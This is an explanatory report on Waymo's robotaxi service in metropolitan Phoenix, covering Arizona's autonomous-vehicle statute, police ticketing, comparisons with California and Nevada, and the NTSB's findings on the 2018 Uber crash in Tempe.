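# Driverless taxis in Phoenix: liability, insurance and safety evidence

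## What driverless taxi services run in Phoenix, and how did they start?

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Metropolitan Phoenix, a desert region of about five million people, had the first public robotaxi service in the United States and still has one of the largest. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs nearly all of the Phoenix service. Riders can summon a car at any hour and travel across several cities.

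Engineers grade such cars on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The scale measures how much of the driving a person still has to do or supervise, not how well the car drives.

| Level | What the car's system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
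| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road the whole time |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving, under set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The difference between Level 3 and Level 4 matters most for law and insurance. A Level 3 car can hand the driving back to a person, who must be awake and in the driver's seat. A Level 4 car can't rely on a person to take over, so its designers must build in a way for it to stop safely when it can't continue. Phoenix's driverless taxis are Level 4. Many private cars that people describe as self-driving, including Teslas running the supervised "Full Self-Driving" software, are only Level 2.

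### From booking to drop-off

The rider opens Waymo's app, enters a destination inside the service area and gets a price and a waiting time. An empty car then drives itself to the pickup point. The rider unlocks it with a phone, sits anywhere except the driver's seat and presses a button to start. During the trip, a screen shows some of what the sensors detect, and the rider can press buttons to call for help, lock the doors or make the car pull over. The car stops where it finds room, sometimes a short walk from the destination, then leaves for its next rider or a depot.

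The car is driven by an automated driving system, the term Arizona law also uses for the hardware and software that together do all the driving. In a Waymo, the system uses a detailed map that the company made beforehand. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cover the car's surroundings on all sides, and the lidar reaches about 300 meters. The software sorts what they detect into cars, people, cyclists and so on, and predicts where each may go next, such as whether a cyclist is about to swing out around a parked truck. It then chooses a path and speed, controls the steering and brakes, and repeats the cycle many times a second. The rider picks the destination and can press a button to make the car pull over, but has no other part in the driving.

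When the software can't handle a scene, such as a row of cones that half closes a lane, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who look at the situation and answer a question about it or suggest a path. Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed in February 2026 that these workers are in the United States and the Philippines. Waymo says they never drive the car. The automated driving system can accept or reject their guidance.

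Because remote workers don't operate the brakes, only the automated driving system can react in time if a child runs into the road. A remote worker who misreads traffic cones can still contribute to a driving error without controlling the car. Separate rider support staff talk to passengers and have no part in the driving.

### When the car cannot continue

A Level 4 car can drive without a human only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. In Phoenix, that domain includes ordinary city streets across the service area, day and night, and the company can widen or narrow it. The domain may not always match the service area shown in the app, because the map doesn't change with the weather.

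Dust is the obvious Phoenix example of a condition that can force a driverless taxi to stop. Summer thunderstorms push walls of it across the Valley, and visibility can drop from miles to a few car lengths in minutes. Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger across Tempe when this happens, and dust this thick is outside the conditions it is designed to drive in. The cameras can no longer pick up the far end of the block, and the dust scatters the lidar pulses. Radar works better and still picks up the vehicle ahead, but it cannot detect lane markings. The system has to detect that its sensor data is inadequate, slow down, and find somewhere to stop, ideally a parking lot or a quiet curb.

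Once the car has stopped there, it is in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The passenger can speak to rider support and wait. If the air clears, the trip may resume. If the car is stuck for some other reason, the company may have to send a person to fetch it.

A driverless car can meet the definition of minimal risk by stopping in a parking lot or in a traffic lane, but some risk remains. On a fast road in blowing dust, the next driver may not see a stationary car. The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) advises human drivers in a dust storm to get as far off the pavement as they can. By that standard, where a driverless car stops matters as well as whether it stops.

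### From Chandler to most of the Valley

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and took its current name in December 2016. It had started testing around Phoenix earlier that year. The region has wide, straight streets and little rain, and the governor had invited testers with a 2015 executive order.

In April 2017 Waymo began taking members of the public as "early riders", with a trained employee, or safety driver, at the wheel. That fall it started running minivans with the driver's seat empty in Chandler, a suburb southeast of Phoenix. Uber was testing its own cars nearby until March 2018, when one of them, with a safety driver aboard, killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe. Waymo kept operating, and in December 2018 it launched a paid service, Waymo One, for a limited group of riders. Most rides had safety drivers at first, but during 2019 some riders got rides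 without one. On October 8, 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to anyone with the app, in about 50 square miles around Chandler.

For two years the service stayed largely suburban. Waymo began a pilot in downtown Phoenix in May 2022 and added trips to Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport in November. In May 2023, it joined its downtown and East Valley territories, added Scottsdale and took in nearly all of Tempe (Waymo, 2023). The service area was then 180 square miles, double its size in late 2022, according to the Copper Courier (2023). At that time, Waymo was giving about 10,000 driverless rides a week across all its cities.

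The company added another 45 square miles later in 2023. In June 2024 it added 90 more, for a total of 315 (*Largest Autonomous Ride-Hail Territory in US Now Even Larger*, 2024).

The figure of 315 square miles for Waymo's service area still appears often, including on Waymo's *Where you can go* page, but it is out of date. In 2026 the company added 55 square miles in the East Valley, including Gilbert and more of Chandler. Business Magazine's *Waymo Expands into East Valley with 55-Square-Mile Addition* puts the new total at "more than 350" square miles, but 315 plus 55 is 370, so one of the figures is imprecise. About 1.4 million people live in the service area. The cars already serve Sky Harbor and Scottsdale Airpark, and ABC15's *Waymo announces new East Valley coverage for autonomous vehicle passengers* reports that they will serve Phoenix-Mesa Gateway Airport "soon".

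Waymo first offered freeway trips to selected riders in November 2025, paused them from May to July 2026, and suspended them again that November in Phoenix and four other markets after California barred its cars from freeways (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service in Phoenix and Other Markets*, 2026). Without freeways, passengers crossing the spread-out region have a slower ride on surface streets.

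Waymo has opened its service to more passengers as its service area has grown. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can ride without an adult if a parent or guardian links their accounts, an option Waymo launched in Phoenix before it reached Nashville in September 2026. Chandler agreed in 2025 to make Waymo part of its public microtransit, a city-run, on-demand alternative to buses. Phoenix riders could also get a Waymo through Uber's app for about three years, but that ended by June 2026, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*. Riders now normally deal with Waymo directly.

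Waymo replaced the Chrysler minivans of its early years with electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, retiring the last minivans in 2023. Its newest model is the Ojai, an electric van with a low floor and room for four riders. Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker, builds the base vehicle in Ningbo and ships it to Mesa, east of Phoenix, where Waymo and its manufacturing partner Magna install the automated driving system. The system includes 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, with small wipers to keep the sensors clean.

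Waymo opened the Ojai to selected Phoenix riders in June 2026 and to all riders in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Since the East Valley expansion, cars for the Phoenix fleet can drive themselves out of the Mesa plant and pick up a first passenger within minutes, In Business Magazine reports. At least three companies are involved in producing an Ojai, which complicates liability if a part is defective.

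Waymo briefly had one serious rival in the Phoenix area. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, began offering driverless rides in a small part of it at the end of 2022. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. Cruise then stopped driverless trips everywhere, including in Phoenix. It resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

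### The service now

According to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, Waymo operates in 15 US cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. It was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and more than 500,000 by October. A November 2026 recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, the best recent figure for the fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Fewer are on the road on any given day because some are charging, in repair or waiting to enter service.

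Phoenix's share of Waymo's rides is less certain. The local expansion announcement mentioned only "thousands of weekly trips", and Waymo's national fleet figure has no published Phoenix breakdown. California's numbers allow a rough estimate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state filings to put the California total at about 357,000 rides a week in September. If the national total was not far above 500,000, that leaves something like 150,000 a week for Phoenix and every other city outside California. Phoenix probably accounts for tens of thousands of them. This estimate could be well off because it combines two figures a month apart, one of them a round number.

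The mileage figures are more certain, because Waymo publishes them by area. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Phoenix accounted for 92.1 million, about a third of the total and the most of any area, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area with 82.4 million and Los Angeles with 67.1 million. Phoenix's early start explains much of its lead, since Waymo now gives far more rides in California.

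Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, which is slightly misleading because the count includes every mile without a human driver, even when the car is empty. Hubbard estimates that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. The national total has grown since June. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it above 300 million, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体.

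No other company runs a comparable service in Phoenix. Tesla, whose robotaxis carry passengers without a supervisor in Texas and Florida, has announced one, but in October Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, still described it as coming "soon". Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. For now, the evidence about driverless taxis in Phoenix is therefore mostly about one company's cars, and much of it comes from that company. Tesla's arrival would change this, and its cars are quite different because they rely on cameras and don't use lidar.

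After an ordinary taxi crash, the police ask what the driver did, a lawyer asks whether the driver was careless, and an insurer has probably already set a premium based on the driver's record. A taxi without a driver requires new ways to determine who is at fault when it injures someone, who pays, and whether it is safe.

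## What does Arizona require before and after a car drives without a person?

Before a car may drive around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, a company must send the state a plan that tells the police how to deal with the car and a written statement that the car meets certain conditions. Arizona doesn't test or license the driving, or approve the service area. Afterward, the company doesn't have to send the state regular reports on crashes, miles or trips. The Arizona Department of Transportation can restrict a dangerous car, but only through a procedure worded more for mechanical problems like worn brakes than for faulty software.

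### From executive orders to a statute

Arizona's first rules came in Executive Order 2015-09, which Governor Doug Ducey signed in August 2015. It told state agencies to support testing on public roads. A licensed driver authorized by the company had to monitor and operate the car, and ADOT could add rules if it saw a need, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The order also created an oversight committee, which first met a year later. Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* found that the committee had met once, or perhaps twice, and done little else.

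Uber moved test cars from California to Arizona in 2016, after refusing California's demand that it license and register them as test vehicles. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state had "no special permits or licensing required". In October 2017, around the time Waymo began running minivans with an empty driver's seat in Chandler, a Chandler police lieutenant told Phoenix New Times that there was "no protocol in place" for driverless vehicles.

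Ducey tightened the rules on March 1, 2018, with Executive Order 2018-04. A company that wanted to run cars with no person inside had to file a written statement with ADOT, and its cars had to stop safely if the automated driving system failed. The order made the company responsible for traffic tickets and told the Arizona Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police agency, to write instructions for officers. The governor's spokesman told the Arizona Daily Star that the state didn't want "Joe's Driverless Car Company" putting "some jalopy" on the road. The order was a weak safeguard against this because any company could file a statement.

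According to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary, a company would lose its permission to operate in Arizona if it broke any applicable law or regulation. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state on March 26, 2018, after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe (Korosec, 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*).

Three years later the Arizona Legislature moved most of this into statute with House Bill 2813, *autonomous vehicles* (2021). The bill passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* summary, and took effect on September 29, 2021. The act numbers its main sections 28-9601 to 28-9608, but Arizona's code lists them as 28-9701 to 28-9708.

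| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 28-9701 | Definitions, including the "on-demand autonomous vehicle network", the legal name for a robotaxi service |
| 28-9702 | Conditions for driving with and without a person |
| 28-9703 | The police protocol that DPS must maintain |
| 28-9704 | Robotaxi networks, which operate under the rules for transportation network companies |
| 28-9705 | Driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles |
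| 28-9706 | Limits on cities and counties, and the agencies that may enforce the chapter |
| 28-9707 | A bar on using traffic law to require a human driver in a car that complies |
| 28-9708 | ADOT's procedure for suspending or restricting a car |

The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* says the act codifies "much of" the 2018 order. The main thing the act leaves out is the order's broad power to revoke permission.

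### Two documents and no driving test

Under section 28-9702, the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, all existing federal and state law applies to autonomous vehicles unless the chapter makes an exception. The company needs neither document if a licensed driver sits in the car and can take over. A Level 4 or 5 car may use public roads without a human driver only if "a person", which can be a company, has submitted both.

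One requirement is a law enforcement interaction plan, which the company submits to ADOT and DPS. The plan must cover every element of the protocol that DPS issued on May 14, 2018. The statute names that protocol by date, so on a plain reading, a later DPS revision would not change what the plan must contain.

The other is a written statement to ADOT with four acknowledgements:

1. Where federal law requires it, the car's automated driving system complies with federal law and safety standards, and the car carries the required certification labels, with a reference to any exemption from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator.
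2. If the automated driving system fails and can no longer do all the driving within its operational design domain, the car will achieve a minimal risk condition.
3. The car is capable of obeying Arizona's traffic and vehicle laws, and the person who submitted the statement may receive a ticket or other penalty if it doesn't.
4. The car meets the state's requirements for title, registration, licensing and insurance.

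The third acknowledgement, about capability, comes closest to a safety requirement. Section 28-9702 sets no minimum standard, such as a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, and requires no evidence with the statement. The second acknowledgement applies more clearly to a failed sensor than to a car that misreads a row of cones and keeps driving.

The Arizona Department of Transportation's (ADOT) instructions match the statute. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver* lists the plan and the statement, but no road test or inspection. For testing with a safety driver aboard, companies affirm their own compliance in an online form, and ADOT promises a reply within 24 to 48 hours, according to its *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*. ADOT lists companies that "have submitted", so the common description of them as having "permission" to operate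 driverless cars makes the process sound more like an examination than it is.

If either document is missing, ADOT may immediately send a cease-and-desist letter that keeps the company's cars off public roads until it files the missing document. ADOT could try to argue that a plainly false statement amounts to a failure to submit, but the section contains no procedure for checking whether a statement is true.

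Subsection E treats the automated driving system, while it is engaged, as the driver or operator "for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws". The system also satisfies electronically any physical act that the law requires of a driver, and it needs no driver's license. Without this provision, a rule that "the driver" must yield would apply to nobody. Subsection E doesn't determine who owes money to an injured person, which is a matter of civil liability.

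The act also adapts a driver's duties after a crash. A driverless car that hurts someone must stop at or near the scene and stay there. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, must promptly contact the police unless the car reports the crash itself. They must also give the people involved the owner's name and address and the car's registration number. These steps satisfy the duty to give information and assistance, according to the Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles* summary. A human driver who injures someone must also give reasonable help in person.

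Waymo needed one more permit to charge for rides. Smart Cities Dive reported that it became a transportation network company in Arizona in early 2018, the same legal category as Uber. The permit is for running a ride business, and getting it involves no assessment of how well the cars drive. Under Section 28-9704, robotaxi networks follow the same rules as other transportation network companies, except any that could reasonably apply only to a human driver.

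### How ADOT could restrict a fleet

Once a company has filed its documents, the procedure in section 28-9708 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, *Enforcement* (2025), is ADOT's "exclusive means" of suspending or restricting the company's cars on safety grounds, apart from the cease-and-desist letter. (Heavy commercial vehicles come under separate safety rules.) The procedure starts when ADOT has evidence that a car is "likely not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people on the highway.

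Suppose that ADOT learns from police reports that several Waymo cars have driven into closed construction zones in one week, and that the cause is a software version that every car in the Phoenix fleet is running. The brakes, tires and steering all work. ADOT would have to go through these steps:

1. Ask the owner, and whoever filed the statement, for relevant information. ADOT sets a reasonable deadline, and the company can answer with documents, a meeting or a demonstration.
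2. Decide, after weighing the answers, that the car *is* not in safe mechanical condition and *does* endanger people. "Likely" is no longer enough.
3. Send a notice of intent to suspend the registration or restrict the car's operation, with reasons and evidence and a deadline for certifying a correction.
4. Wait for the certification. If it arrives and is accurate, the section provides for no suspension.
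5. Suspend or restrict the car if the company misses the deadline or ADOT finds the certification untrue. If the company later submits the required certification, ADOT must lift the measure on receiving it.

A company that disputes the finding has ten days from the date of the notice to request a hearing, which must take place within 60 days of the request. The company can then go to court. The section doesn't specify whether a suspension must wait for the hearing.

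The first dispute would probably be over the word "mechanical". Waymo could argue that a car with sound hardware is in safe mechanical condition however badly its software handles cones. ADOT could reply that the same section gives "adjustments made to the automated driving system" as an example of how a company might fix the problem, which would make little sense if a software fault could never trigger the procedure. I think ADOT's reading is better, but Waymo's relies on the ordinary meaning of "mechanical", and a judge could accept it.

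The section also refers throughout to "an autonomous vehicle" and to the registration of "that autonomous vehicle", but a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. ADOT could argue that evidence about one car is evidence about all of them and send a single notice for the fleet, or it could send one for each registration. Waymo could reply that a car that has never entered a construction zone endangers nobody. A federal recall avoids this problem because it covers a group of vehicles at once.

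Waymo could send out a software update, certify the correction and keep every car in service. That may be a good outcome if the update works, but the section doesn't let ADOT halt the cars on the first day while it checks. ADOT can issue an immediate order only for missing paperwork. In 2018 the governor could suspend Uber within the month. The 2021 act doesn't mention the governor, so it is unclear whether a governor could still do that without going through ADOT's procedure.

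There is no public report of ADOT using section 28-9708 against any company, but it may have sent requests for information, which the section doesn't require it to announce.

### What cities can't do

Phoenix, Tempe and the other cities in the service area have almost no say in these requirements. Section 28-9706 bars a county, city or town from imposing "any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles or the people who operate them. Under that wording, Phoenix can't cap the number of Waymos, charge a fee per trip, require the company to share crash data or keep empty cars out of a neighborhood at night.

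Public airports are the exception. They may charge robotaxi companies reasonable fees, consistent with what they charge similar services, and decide where the cars wait and pick up passengers. Sky Harbor can therefore set terms for Waymo at the terminal curb that the city can't set elsewhere. A city that pays for rides, as Chandler does for its microtransit, can presumably also negotiate conditions as a customer.

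At the state level, only ADOT and DPS may implement or enforce the chapter, and neither may adopt rules that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome". A company could challenge a new ADOT reporting rule on that ground. Senate Bill 1466, the Arizona Legislature's *autonomous vehicles* proposal, would amend parts of the chapter.

### Who gets the ticket

City police can still enforce ordinary traffic law when a car has no human driver. The Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Law Enforcement Protocol for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) explains how. Officers look up the car in the state's motor vehicle records and send the citation to the registered owner by mail or email. After a crash, they record the owner and insurer on the Arizona Crash Report and give those details to the other drivers and anyone hurt. If the driverless car broke a traffic law and caused the crash, the officer may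 cite the owner.

Under the statute, the ticket may go to the person who submitted the written statement, while the protocol sends it to the registered owner. These are the same when a company owns its fleet and files its own paperwork, but they could differ if one company supplied the driving system and another owned the cars. Passengers don't count as the driver, though an adult can get a ticket for a child in the car who isn't properly buckled in.

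The protocol also lists what a company must tell first responders:

- how to reach a fleet support specialist whenever the cars are operating
- how to get the car off the road safely
- how to recognize that it is in autonomous mode, and how to tow it
- which cities it will operate in
- any other hazards the manufacturer thinks they should know about

The delivery company Nuro gave police eight pages of instructions, according to Phoenix New Times' *Nuro Tells Police How to Stop Unmanned Vehicles in Arizona*. To stop one of its early vehicles, police were to rely on staff following in a chase car.

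Arizona's requirements don't include access to video. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found from police records that most hit-and-runs involving Waymos in metro Phoenix go unsolved, and that officers repeatedly asked the company for footage but didn't receive it. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order for privacy reasons.

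The best-documented police stop was in Phoenix on June 19, 2024, shortly after 11 a.m. An officer saw an empty Waymo driving in the oncoming lanes beside construction work near 7th and Osborn Road. According to dispatch records cited by Putman in *BWC*, it also ran a red light and "freaked out". When the officer turned on his lights, the car drove through the intersection and into a parking lot. The Independent's *Nobody's home* describes body camera video of the car connecting him to rider support after he walked up to the driver's window.

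Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs. It said the car was blocked from returning to the correct lane for about 30 seconds and drove on to clear the intersection. The incident lasted about a minute. The officer didn't issue a ticket, and the dispatch record reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER".

That was legally wrong. The protocol had been in force for six years and the statute for nearly three, and either would have let the officer cite the company. *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police*, from FOX 10 Phoenix, reports that Phoenix police say they can cite Waymo but don't often need to. But a police spokesperson told The Verge it was "not feasible" to ticket the company. Few stops would lead to a ticket if this one didn't, because running a red light in the wrong lane is about as clear a violation as an officer is likely to see.

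Police also dealt with Waymo cars in two incidents in November 2026. A crash near 20th Street and Van Buren involved two of the cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others hurt. Police were investigating, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026). Then, on the night of November 20, a Waymo crossed police tape at the scene of another serious crash, near Glendale Avenue (Christiansen, 2026, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*).

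Accounts of the tape incident differ. Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection, and that Waymo's support staff guided it out after an officer called them. Waymo says its car, which had no passengers, had already stopped when an officer strung tape from a pole to the bumper of a police SUV. By its account, the tape came loose and fell, and the car inched forward, then stopped again when the officer signaled. If Waymo is right, the mistake was much smaller than the headlines suggested. News coverage of these two incidents mentions no citation.

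Even a ticket that reached Waymo would have limited effect. A person who gets enough tickets can lose their driver's license, but the automated driving system doesn't have one. The chapter does not link tickets to ADOT's power over registrations, although ADOT could use them as evidence.

### How California and Nevada do it

California requires a company to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it operates driverless cars. The DMV can withdraw the permit on its own authority, as it did with Cruise after the 2023 pedestrian accident in San Francisco. Ticketing driverless cars used to be at least as hard in California as in Arizona, because California police could cite only human drivers until a new law took effect on July 1, 2026.

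Former assembly member Phil Ting, who sponsored the law, explained it in KJZZ's *California will be able to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations* (2026). Ting first wanted police to ticket the cars just as they ticket people, but found that the courts didn't know how to handle it. Under the final version, an officer's report goes to the DMV, which takes it up with the company and can revoke the permit if the company doesn't fix the problem. Companies must also give police and firefighters a way to talk to a human who can get the car to move. Ting said nobody from another state, including Arizona, had been in touch about the law.

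California's DMV used its powers again in November 2026. Three Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Focal News reported that the DMV then found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo responded by stopping its freeway rides in Phoenix as well, though ADOT had not announced any action.

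Neighboring Nevada takes an approach in between. On August 20, 2026, its Transportation Authority approved three companies to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. For the first 12 months, Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars, and Waymo and Aviari Services up to 1,000 each. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), the companies must supply inspection documents, report crashes, keep maintenance records and give first responders a 24-hour contact. They also need approval before they change the service area or operating conditions, whereas in Arizona Waymo could add 55 square miles of the East Valley without asking the state.

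Nevada's announcement doesn't mention a driving test either. The permits let the state limit how fast a fleet expands and give it a record of what happens as the fleet grows. The caps are also generous, since 5,000 cars is more than Waymo had nationwide in November.

### The argument over light rules

Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group in Phoenix, supports Arizona's approach in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane* (2025). He argues that regulators should allow new technology by default and that people who want restrictions should have to show why they are needed. Companies get one set of rules across the state instead of a different one in each city. Norman contrasts Arizona's approach with a wait of more than two years between proposal and deployment in California, and counts 13 companies that had gone through Arizona's process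 by 2025.

Under Arizona's rules, Phoenix got driverless taxis early and has continued to attract investment. In June 2026, Waymo paid $220 million for the former Chrysler proving grounds, nearly 5,500 acres northwest of the city (Vanek, 2026, *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*).

It is harder to say how much of this the rules caused. Uber's move in 2016 is good evidence that some companies chose Arizona to avoid permits. But Arizona also offered dry weather and wide streets, and Waymo has grown in California despite the permits there, now giving far more rides in that state than in Phoenix. Light rules probably brought the service to Phoenix sooner. They matter less to a company that already operates in both states and has the staff to handle California's permit applications.

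The argument against Arizona's approach is that it leaves the state with little data and limited power over companies. Norman acknowledges that the state's data reporting requirements are "minimal" and that ADOT has only the powers the statute spells out, but regards the limit on ADOT's powers as a benefit because it gives companies certainty. If a Waymo nearly hits a resident, the city council can't do anything and ADOT may not be able to do much. Jonathan Handel, a technology attorney who has testified to California officials about autonomous vehicles, told Focal News after the tape incident that the public needs enforceable safety rules and third-party research.

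The lack of state data weakens both sides of the argument. Norman's evidence that the cars are safe comes from Waymo, and critics have no state figures to test it against. California's filings let outsiders count Waymo's rides there, but Arizona has no equivalent. An Arizona official who wanted to know whether the cars had become safer over the past year would have to start with Waymo's website, federal crash reports and any local police records.

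## Who was held responsible for the 2018 death in Tempe?

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, was the only person a court punished for the death. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the company settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so it never had to defend its software or test program before a jury. The family also sued Tempe and the state, but the outcome is unclear.

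### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of Mill Avenue in Tempe. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It was on its second loop of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

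The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car had time to stop, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

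| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
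| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but she was now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement partly from its type. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time.

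Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people jaywalked and trained its safety drivers to watch for them. The drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

### Why the car didn't brake

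With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognized that a collision was imminent. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that it could check that the hazard was real and the safety driver could take over. The car did not alert the driver when this pause began.

After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert and began slowing the car 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

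The pause probably did not cause Herzberg's death. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 meters per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate the car needed about 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, more time than it had left. Without the pause, the software could have reduced the impact speed, but it couldn't have stopped the car within Uber's limits. The software's more serious failure was tracking Herzberg for the 4.4 seconds before the pause without predicting where she was going.

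The Volvo also had an emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its emergency braking system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, also found that a standard Volvo would have avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down a lot.

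Uber changed the software after the crash so that it kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer paused before braking. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash.

### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez was looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, according to the NTSB. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the crash and lasted about five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

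She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet Uber had mounted in the car for logging events, but the tablet's data show that she didn't touch it. Her lawyers later said instead that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). She wasn't watching the road in either account. If the lawyers' account is true, it would make Uber look worse, because the company's own work tools helped distract her.

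It was less clear at first whether an attentive driver could have saved Herzberg. Courthouse News reported that Tempe police released a 22-second video in which she walks out of darkness just before the car hits her. The video made the road look much darker than it was. When police put an officer with a bicycle at the scene four nights later, another officer could see her from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates a real driver's chances. The NTSB allowed for the curve before the crash site and still estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

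### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight.

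The findings about Uber are specific:

- Its self-driving division, with more than 1,000 staff, had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.
- In the fall of 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.
- It had cameras pointing at the safety drivers but seldom checked the video. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them.

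Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed video of Vasquez. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself and received a performance reward a few months before the crash. Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

Uber's earlier crash record would not have made the danger obvious. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. If the company looked only at which vehicle hit the other, it could have concluded that its cars drove safely.

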